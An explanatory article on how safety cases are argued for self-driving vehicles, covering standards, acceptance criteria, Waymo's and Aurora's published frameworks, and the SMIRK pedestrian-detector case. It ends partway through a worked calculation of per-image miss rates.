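# Safety cases for self-driving vehicles and drones: how they are argued, what miles and flight hours prove, and where learned perception and prediction failed

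## What a safety case is and why learned software is hard to argue for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and companies that build self-driving cars and delivery drones now write them too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require a manufacturer to show, through a documented safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

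An inspector can test a seat belt by pulling on it with a known force, but there is no equivalent test for driving across a city, because nobody can list in advance everything the car will meet there. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) calls such a setting, which engineers cannot fully specify at design time, an "open context". The maker therefore has to argue that the car is safe and lay out the reasons so that an outsider can find any weak points.

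### Terms

A claim is a statement that the maker has to show is true, either with evidence or with smaller claims that support it. Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument.

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions: harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, a hazard is a source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A car that fails to slow down hurts nobody on an empty road but is dangerous when a pedestrian is ahead, and how often that happens depends on where and when the car drives. A safety claim therefore means little unless it includes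 the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the maker designed the system. Standards call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

A narrow domain makes the argument easier, but the vehicle can still encounter the conditions it excludes. UL (2023), an American safety organisation, uses snow as an example in the scope text of its standard UL 4600. A maker may exclude snow, but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip. The safety case then has to argue that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that such stops will be rare enough where it operates for their extra risk to be acceptable.

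How much a safety case must show also depends on who is driving. The engineering society SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software together, drives the car, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the ADS does the whole driving task within its operating domain and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody has to watch the road.

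*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It uses a lane-keeping assistant to show what a human driver contributes. A violent steering movement would throw the car out of its lane before anyone could correct it, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no camera or learned software. The car can then only drift gently, and the driver can correct that. One lane-keeping failure in every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and ordinary road tests can demonstrate that rate. Without the driver, the software has to notice and correct every such drift, and the tolerable failure rate falls by orders of magnitude.

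### From sensor to brake

An automated car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will move. Planning software chooses a path and a speed that keep the car clear of the objects' predicted positions, and control software converts the plan into steering and braking. At 60 km/h a car covers 50 metres in three seconds, so these steps have to repeat many times a second.

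Perception and prediction are usually learned, meaning engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing rules. Planning may be learned, hand-written or a mixture, and the software that works the brakes is mostly conventional. An error in one part can cause errors in the parts that use its output. If perception labels someone on a motorised scooter as a pedestrian, the predicted speed will be walking pace, and a planner that works as designed will leave too little room. Explaining a crash therefore requires finding out which part failed and what the other parts received from it.

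### A small argument, worked through

Many safety cases use goal structuring notation (GSN) to draw the argument as a tree. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, circles hold evidence, and rounded boxes hold context such as the operating domain.

The top claim is "the vehicle yields to pedestrians in this district". Its context is a map of the district's streets, a top speed of 50 km/h, and driving by day or night, in rain but not snow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) supplies part of the definition that "yields" also needs. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden from view, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The strategy is to support the claim with an argument about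 each step from sensor to brake.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception detects pedestrians early enough for the car to stop | Detection rates on labelled recordings from the district, by distance, light and weather |
| Prediction recognises in time that a pedestrian will cross | Forecasts compared with what people in the recordings did next |
| The planner gives way whenever a forecast path conflicts with its own | Simulation runs, and track tests with dummies |
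| Brakes and computers carry out the plan, or the car stops safely | Fault analysis and hardware failure rates |
| The car stays inside its operating domain | Tests of the map boundary and of the response to sudden snow |

A defeater appears when an engineer notices that the team made nearly all its recordings between May and September. The recordings include hardly any people in dark winter coats, under umbrellas, on wet streets at five in the afternoon. The detection rates are correct as measured, but they no longer support the claim about perception, which covers the whole year. The maker can record through the winter and test again, or withdraw the cars on dark wet evenings. It can also leave the doubt standing in the document and argue that the remaining risk is small, but it cannot honestly leave the defeater out.

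The top claim can be false even when every sub-claim holds. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that publishes guidance on vehicle software, attributes this to properties that emerge only when the parts work together and to wrong assumptions by one party about another's work. In the invented district, the prediction team might test its software on hand-labelled tracks, which are smooth and unbroken. The real perception software might pass its own test and still stop detecting a pedestrian for half a second at a time. The car could then fail to yield even though both teams had met their targets.

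### Faults and insufficiencies

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is the car industry's main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. It covers faults such as a broken wire, a flipped bit in memory or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in that situation and how well people could control the outcome, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. All of this presupposes that the intended function is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pothole at full speed. If nobody specified that the car should slow for bad road surfaces, this is not a malfunction under the standard.

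The rating also fails when the car makes its own decisions. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) considers a car whose weakened brakes can slow it at no more than 4 m/s². An engineer can estimate how often human drivers need to brake harder than that. But an automated car with information about its weak brakes can keep a longer gap and drive more slowly. How often it needs to brake harder therefore depends on the software being assessed, so using that frequency as an input would be circular. The paper also describes the list of situations to rate as "virtually infinite" unless the operating domain is very limited.

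ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, which ISO 26262 leaves out. These are hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the designed function is not good enough. Nolte and colleagues divide them into gaps in the specification, such as when the designers never provided for a fire hose lying across the road, and gaps in performance, such as when the designers provided for pedestrians but the detector misses one in low sun. ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether the maker knows of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

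| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight. Tests confirm that the car copes, and engineers repeat them after each software change. | A pedestrian with low sun behind, dazzling the camera. Engineers redesign the function or narrow the operating domain. |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, though nobody has shown it. | The target of road tests, simulation and monitoring after release. Any example becomes known once somebody writes it down. |

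Engineers aim to shrink the hazardous column. They can address the known part by redesigning the system. For the unknown part, they can only search for hazards and then argue that any they haven't found must be rare. That argument is statistical, and the number of miles it requires is a large subject of its own.

A learned detector makes the search harder because there is no complete specification to check it against. For a brake controller, an engineer can write down the deceleration that should follow from each pedal pressure and compare it with what happens. For a pedestrian detector, an engineer can easily specify the output. Werling and colleagues give the example of detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. But nobody can define, in pixels and laser returns, every way a pedestrian may appear, which is why engineers turned to training. The training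 examples stand in for the missing definition, and the test examples are only a further sample. If neither set contains wheelchair users at night, a perfect score doesn't show whether the detector can recognise them. Reading the code helps little, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights rather than rules a reviewer could follow.

ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve each error they find. Werling and colleagues object that perception does not work like that: intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate the 50-metre requirement, and an improved detector will have others. Their answer is to accept that each sensor sometimes misses and to design the car so that a single miss does no damage. In their example a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0,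 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss together, and for independent sensors that probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car as a sealed box would take some 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

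This calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in a thousand happens in conditions, such as thick fog, that defeat two of the sensors at once. The car then fails about once in a thousand encounters, some ninety times more often than calculated, and more than a third of samples of 1,000 encounters would include no such case. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or condition makes several safeguards, or several vehicles, fail together. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and include a later step to examine how the failures depend on one another. A safety case should state independence as a claim and support it with its own evidence.

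### The newer standards

UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address when no human supervises the vehicle. Its third edition added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems and on monitoring them afterwards (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, 2025). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a development cycle for AI components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes this cycle as beginning with a safety argument and safety requirements, then moving on to managing data and developing the model.

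These documents fill only part of the gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into an error rate for the AI component. Werling and colleagues point out that this breakdown is the hard part, and that ISO 21448 calls for one at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. The standards fit newer kinds of model even less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) works through a goal-structured argument about delayed steering in a vehicle that contains a large language model, and finds the solutions in both standards incomplete.

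Compliance documents alone do not make an argument either. Loba and colleagues report that carmakers widely treat the safety case as a final task shortly before release. A team that gathers its evidence first tends to build the argument around what it has, and can easily overlook a claim that has no evidence. Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the argument and the vehicle together from the concept stage, so that they can still change the design if they find a gap in the argument.

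### How safe is safe enough

UL 4600 expressly leaves out of scope the question of what level of risk is acceptable to society. An acceptance criterion is the test that sets this level, often a rate or a comparison with human drivers. Safety engineers have many such criteria. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several from other industries, including the rule that an operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For automated driving, the debate is mostly about the following criteria.

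The car industry's standards define safety as the **absence of unreasonable risk**, without giving a numerical limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses an industry white paper in which the limit depends on "valid societal moral concepts". The European regulation is more concrete and defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. The UN rules compare the system with a competent and careful driver. This should be a harder test than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Nolte and colleagues found passages in a German regulation that require authorities to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", a condition that, taken literally, would forbid every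 vehicle on the road.

**A positive risk balance** requires that using the system lowers risk on average compared with human drivers. The simplest version compares total casualties. Werling and colleagues apply a stricter version, which compares rates separately at each level of injury and requires the system's rate, multiplied by a safety margin *k* greater than 1, to stay below the human rate. Koopman and Widen observe that the white paper treats a positive risk balance as its objective but does not make clear how this connects to its own definition of safety.

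**A quantitative limit for each class of harm** does without the comparison. Warg and colleagues propose separate maximums for deaths, severe injuries and light injuries per hour of driving. Engineers then sort all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as collisions with pedestrians below and above 10 km/h, and estimate how much each type adds to each class of harm. The total for each class must be less than its limit. Warg and colleagues do not set the limits, which they treat as a matter for society, customers and the state of the art.

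A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Werling and colleagues made up the human figures below for an example, and the two systems and the limits are also invented.

| Per billion hours of driving | Human drivers | Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight injuries | 750 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Severe injuries | 140 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Deaths | 10 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
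| All casualties | 900 | – | 375 | 244 |

System A passes the simple risk balance because it causes less than half as many casualties as human drivers. However, it kills 50% more people than they do, and its death toll is three times the limit. System B passes every test. But suppose all four people it killed were wheelchair users crossing at night, and the maker knew its detector missed them and had a correction ready but did not install it. Regardless of the totals, few courts would call that risk reasonable.

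A system can also meet the fixed limit and still be less safe than human drivers. People seldom kill anyone in a slow motorway jam. If they cause one death per billion hours there and an automated system causes three, the system is within the limit of five but causes three times as many deaths as the drivers it replaces. Werling and colleagues note that a smaller operating domain may bring a stricter comparison if human drivers have fewer accidents there. Because the criteria can give such different results, a manufacturer that chose one after seeing its system's results could often find one that the system passes. ISO/TS 5083 places the choice in the safety strategy, before the design work, though ISO offers absence of unreasonable risk, a quantitative risk balance and a quantitative criterion as example solutions.

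## Waymo's published safety case for driverless operation

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The main claim of its safety case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Twelve acceptance criteria support that claim, and only some compare the cars with human drivers.

Waymo staff set out the argument in three main papers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes the test methods and how executives decide whether a version of the system is ready. By the time it was published, the company's cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those without a human driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company turns these methods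 into a safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria for approving a release. None of the three is the safety case itself, and Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call theirs "a methods paper, not a results paper".

### Three layers of hazard

Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, come from how the car drives. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet in a city, where a stranger may get into a car or a worker may secure cargo badly.

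The layers call for different kinds of evidence. Much of the architectural layer is conventional engineering, such as duplicate brakes and steering and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. Engineers can write requirements for these parts and test each one. Errors in perception, prediction and planning appear in the behavioural layer, where the possible inputs are endless and Waymo relies on simulation and statistics. The operational layer is largely procedure. It includes the remote staff who respond to a car's requests for help with confusing scenes, and who can tell the car to pull over but cannot steer it.

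The layers overlap, and a hazard in one may be fixed in another. If a car drives too fast past parked vans that hide pedestrians, engineers can move a sensor, make the planner slow down where the view is blocked, or keep the fleet off that street. The safety case therefore covers the driving software and the rest of the taxi service, including dispatch and roadside help.

The approach assumes that Waymo can list hazards exhaustively enough, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper. Sorting hazards into layers does not remove the problem of unknown ones.

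### Five dimensions for acceptance criteria

To check that the criteria leave no part of the driving unexamined, Waymo places each behavioural criterion along five dimensions:

- Severity is how badly an event could hurt someone. It can also include breaches of traffic law that make a serious event more likely.
- Conflict role separates the initiator, who does something surprising, from the responder, who has to react to it.
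- Behavioural capability may mean obeying the rules of the road, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun.
- System status is either normal or degraded by a fault.
- Level of aggregation separates criteria that judge a single event from those that judge a rate over many events.

Waymo wants criteria at both levels of aggregation, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness.

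Severity is a continuous scale, but the other four dimensions have two, three, two and two values, which makes 24 combinations. The company's collision-avoidance tests, described below, cover only the combination in which a responder avoids a collision, the system is working normally, and performance is judged in aggregate. A car with a failed sensor that cuts off a cyclist is an initiator in a degraded state, so Waymo has to assess that case with another method.

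### Is the argument credible?

For each criterion, the safety case includes a claim that the criterion gives an explicit way to evaluate some part of the driving. Two smaller claims support that claim: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it.

Waymo tests these claims with what it calls a case credibility assessment. Reviewers ask whether each criterion in the argument makes sense and whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim. They also assess the evidence for confidence and coverage. Confidence depends on sound engineering methods and on staff having followed the procedure consistently. Coverage means that the evidence represents the conditions in the claim, so recordings made only in summer would fail. Internal audits then check that employees do what the document describes.

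The safety case consists of tables in ordinary language, with no GSN tree. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised tree diagrams for encouraging confirmation bias, since they lead the writer to collect support for a conclusion already reached. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may also apply to their tables. They added a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writer must name alternatives and explain why Waymo rejected them.

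Safety experts who did not develop the test methods write Waymo's safety case. The methods' owners then check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. The separation helps the writers find defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, but all of them work inside the company.

Waymo developed its methods first and then wrote the formal safety case around them, the order that Loba and colleagues warn against. Waymo argues that a case built this way describes what employees actually do, whereas one written from the top down may describe a process nobody follows. That seems right, but the approach depends heavily on the check that the twelve criteria are jointly sufficient, which Waymo has not published.

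### The twelve release criteria

Waymo applies the criteria to a particular combination of software, vehicle, operating domain and fleet size. Three of the criteria are mainly statistical, two are mixed, and seven depend mainly on engineering judgement or on whether staff completed a process.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of each hazard, with estimated probability and worst plausible harm | Judgement and process |
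| 2. Cybersecurity | Difficulty of an attack and its possible consequences | Judgement |
| 3. Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any without a pass | Process, with judgement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts, compared with a model of an attentive driver | Statistical |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Statistical |
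| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Statistical |
| 7. Rules of the road | Test scores and violation rates, plus a review of selected events | Mixed |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement, informed by rates |
| 9. High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and confidence that few remain undiscovered | Mixed |
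| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by the worst harm they could plausibly cause | Judgement |
| 11. Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time | Process, with judgement |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring after release, and the ability to suspend service | Process, with judgement |

Even the statistical criteria need assumptions. For the fifth criterion, Waymo described two ways to predict collisions before a driverless release. Engineers can replay old driving logs with the new software in control, which gives an enormous number of miles. They can also test the new software on the road with a safety driver and simulate only what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The second method is more credible because the software was driving most of the time, but it is much slower. Both require a model of how other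 people would have reacted to the car, which Waymo acknowledges adds uncertainty, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

### From twelve results to one decision

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle, which addresses, within the company, the worry that a manufacturer could choose whichever criterion its system passed. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Favarò and colleagues left all targets out of the 2025 paper.

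According to the same paper, the Board weighs the results qualitatively because nobody can yet add up the risks from so many sources into a single figure. No criterion formally outranks the others, but a single event can still block a release or restrict a service already running, and both have happened.

The Board sets limits when it approves a release. It can exclude an unfamiliar condition such as denser fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo predicts one serious injury per 10 million miles and caps a release at 2 million miles. The expected number of serious injuries is then 0.2. The cap limits the harm the fleet is likely to do before engineers discover a problem, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a person crossing in front of one of the cars.

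Waymo can impose such conditions because it keeps control of its cars after release, unlike a manufacturer that sells its cars. *Safe to Deploy*, a Waymo article on the criteria, describes using crash data from the road to confirm the earlier predictions.

### One claim, down to the evidence

In the best documented branch of its safety case, Waymo claims roughly that when another road user does something surprising, the car avoids a collision at least as well as a sober, attentive driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

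**Is the criterion reasonable?** The standard of comparison is a computer model of a driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Researchers fitted its reaction time to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The formula is a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A child who darts out produces a short ramp-up and a quick response, while a car that drifts slowly across a lane produces a longer one. Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the model driver faster and the test harder. At 50 km/h, a fifth of a second less leaves almost three metres more for braking. The paper gives neither value of *a*.

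In some ways the modeled driver is better than any person. It never looks away, and the simulation runs braking alone, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best outcome, while a human has to pick one maneuver.

The evidence that this is a demanding standard comes from reconstructed crashes. Kusano and colleagues cite work by John Scanlon and others at Waymo, who simulated real fatal collisions with the model in place of the driver responding to someone else's error. The model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. That is a strong result, but the real drivers had all failed to avoid these crashes, and some may have been distracted or slow. The simulations show that attention would have saved many of the victims, though they are weaker evidence of how the model compares with a good driver in the far more common conflicts that end without a crash.

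Most collision-avoidance tests start on a closed track. Staff act out a conflict with real vehicles, or with dummies where people would be in danger, and record the sensor data. Engineers can then move the recorded road users or change their speeds until a collision becomes likely. A simulator feeds the data to the perception, prediction and planning software and calculates what the car would do. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light rail vehicles, engineers generate the sensor data artificially.

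Waymo already had a library of scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona. San Francisco and central Phoenix had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as Chandler, and in San Francisco the cars were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at high speed 17 times as often in the two city areas. The team added scenarios to the library, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd and another jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

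The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with another vehicle, sorted into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group the car had to do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injury events, and it did. A serious injury event was a collision in which the predicted probability of a serious injury was at least 5% between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car, or 1.5% for child pedestrians.

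Waymo did not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell how narrowly the car passed. The car can also pass despite crashing in several scenarios that the model driver would have avoided. In an average group of about 370 scenarios, for example, it passes if it crashes in 12 and the model crashes in 14. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation, particularly since the model always gets the best manoeuvre. They use small groups so that good performance in one type of conflict cannot offset poor performance in another.

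To check whether the simulator could be trusted, the team ran the same software through the tests about ten times. In 95% of cases, the group scores changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. Staff also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies, letting the car drive on even if it was going to hit one. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did, so that any error would count against the car. This check is sensible, but it works only with targets that a car can safely hit, so it leaves out conflicts with other vehicles, which make up more than half of the scenario set.

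To check how well its scenario library covered the city, Waymo reviewed 419 conflicts from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation then predicted a collision. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), and 46 of these involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues read this as a sign that the library covered most of what the cars met, and they added the missing scenes. The result could equally be read as a shortcoming, since years of preparation had left out a quarter of the simulated collisions. The paper does not report the share missing from the next 419 conflicts, which would be a more useful measure.

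The tests also concentrate on conflicts that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the model driver, because Waymo reasons that the car and the model would have the same outcome in those extreme cases. That is a safe assumption for hopeless conflicts but not for trivial ones, since learned perception can fail in a scene that any attentive person would handle easily, for instance because of unusual clothing. Waymo leaves such failures to other methods, including separate tests of the perception system and the simulated deployments. So even this well-documented claim depends on evidence from parts of the safety case about which the company has published much less.

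The final step also involves judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. Engineers found that it braked early and hard where the old version had passed close to the pedestrian. They considered the new behaviour more cautious and, since the group still passed, changed nothing. They may well have been right, but their decision relied on their interpretation of a measured result that had become worse.

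### Aurora's framework for trucks

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021 as a GSN tree. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur.
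- Continuously improving: the company evaluates potential safety issues and corrects those that pose an unreasonable risk.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in cases of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases cover similar ground. Waymo's collision tests would fit under Aurora's "proficient" claim, its duplicate brakes under "fail-safe" and its field monitoring under "continuously improving". Aurora starts by dividing its top claim into conditions that must hold and then looks for evidence, so missing support is easy to see. Waymo starts with the methods it uses and asks what each one covers. However, Aurora's public tree leaves out the evidence, so outsiders can see more of the argument's structure than they can with Waymo's but are no better able to judge its strength.

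Some of the evidence is also harder to get for trucks. Kusano and colleagues point out that soft dummy vehicles cannot reproduce every conflict at motorway speed, so developers must rely more on artificial sensor data. The model driver would also need new measurements, because its reaction times come from people driving cars.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read and criticise the methods, as above. The operating domain is public in California, where a Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission includes a map and description of the area that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. Crash data are also partly public. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, used federal reports to count 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April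 2026. It had to estimate the mileage for that period from the company's occasional announcements. The estimate was 116 million miles, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million, so the crash rate could vary by 30% depending on the figure chosen.

The targets, the full scenario library, the scores for each group and the completed tables of claims and evidence remain unpublished. Waymo has given two reasons, one of which concerns the targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first have to agree on which measures to use. But a company can disclose the targets it already uses without waiting for others to adopt them. The journal version of their paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, 2026), has "proposed criteria" in its subtitle where the earlier version had "approval guidelines".

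The other reason is competition. When somebody asked California for Waymo's permit application, the company supplied a redacted copy, the requester objected, and Waymo sued the Department of Motor Vehicles to keep the redactions. According to The Next Web (2022), the withheld material included analyses of collisions and the company's internal process for correcting their causes. Government Technology reported that Waymo argued in the lawsuit that disclosure would have "a chilling effect across the industry", because developers would hesitate to invest if California released their trade secrets. The court granted a preliminary injunction. A spokesman told Gizmodo that technical details the company shares with regulators are not always suitable for the public. The argument is plausible for sensor designs and perhaps for the scenario library, which took years to build, but it is harder to see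 what a competitor would gain from learning the highest collision rate that Waymo will accept.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors read the safety case policies for creating claims and identifying evidence, and interviewed employees to see whether they applied these policies. They found that the programme followed an industry guideline and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and spent several days on site.

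According to Waymo, the auditors examined how the company produces and manages its safety case. Waymo does not say in its announcement that they reran the collision tests or judged whether the targets are strict enough. A review of procedures cannot establish as much as Waymo claims when it concludes that the remote assistance audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence". An earlier review examined the driving more directly. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests of how the cars behave around emergency services, and confirmed that the cars could recognise instructions from police officers and handle an active accident scene.

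## SMIRK: an open safety case for one learned pedestrian detector

Waymo's papers explain how the company argues that a whole car is safe, but it has not published most of the evidence about its neural networks. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that a Swedish research project built inside a driving simulator. They also released the code, the test reports and 185 gigabytes of images. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its detector was small even in 2022, so the scores are of historical interest, but anyone can still check the argument against the data.

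The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own claims and evidence, and the process yields 34 documents. AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the surrounding system as given, so any mistake in them carries over into the argument about the network.

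SMIRK combines neural networks with conventional code. When the radar detects an object, the code calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. If YOLOv5s finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

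### Scope and requirements

In the first stage, engineers work out how the network could contribute to an accident. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian may be fatal, although the driver is still in charge and can brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

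The operating domain is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The second stage turns the two hazards into requirements for the network. Within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss the pedestrian no more than once. It must also work regardless of the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. The evidence that these are the right requirements comes from a formal inspection. Engineers from the partner organisations read the document separately, then met to compare their findings. The inspection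 led to the requirements on size and appearance.

An inspection can catch omissions, but it cannot establish that 93% accuracy is enough. Borg and colleagues took that figure from an example performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed in a feasibility analysis and system tests that it worked for SMIRK. None of this shows how many collisions a detector with 93% accuracy would allow.

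A 7% miss rate may be tolerable even in a system that protects pedestrians, because the detector gets ten images a second and a car at 70 km/h travels less than two metres between images. Safety depends on how many images the detector misses during one encounter.

### From a crash to a single image

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how to derive a per-image requirement from a crash rate. Their example is a network that detects cars in lidar data, ten times a second, in a vehicle approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They break the crash rate into three factors:

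crash rate = how often the situation arises × chance of a dangerous series of misses × chance that such a series ends in a crash.

Physics and simulation were combined to find out what makes a series of missed detections dangerous. In the worst case, a crash follows if the vehicle stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five images. The tracking software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss at least 14 of the images in an approach, which has at most 55.

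On 1,479 test images of ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time. Allowing for sampling error, Salay and colleagues use 6.7%. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 images is

Σ C(55, *k*) × 0.067^*k* × 0.933^(55−*k*), for *k* from 14 to 55, ≈ 0.0000115,

or about one in 87,000 approaches.

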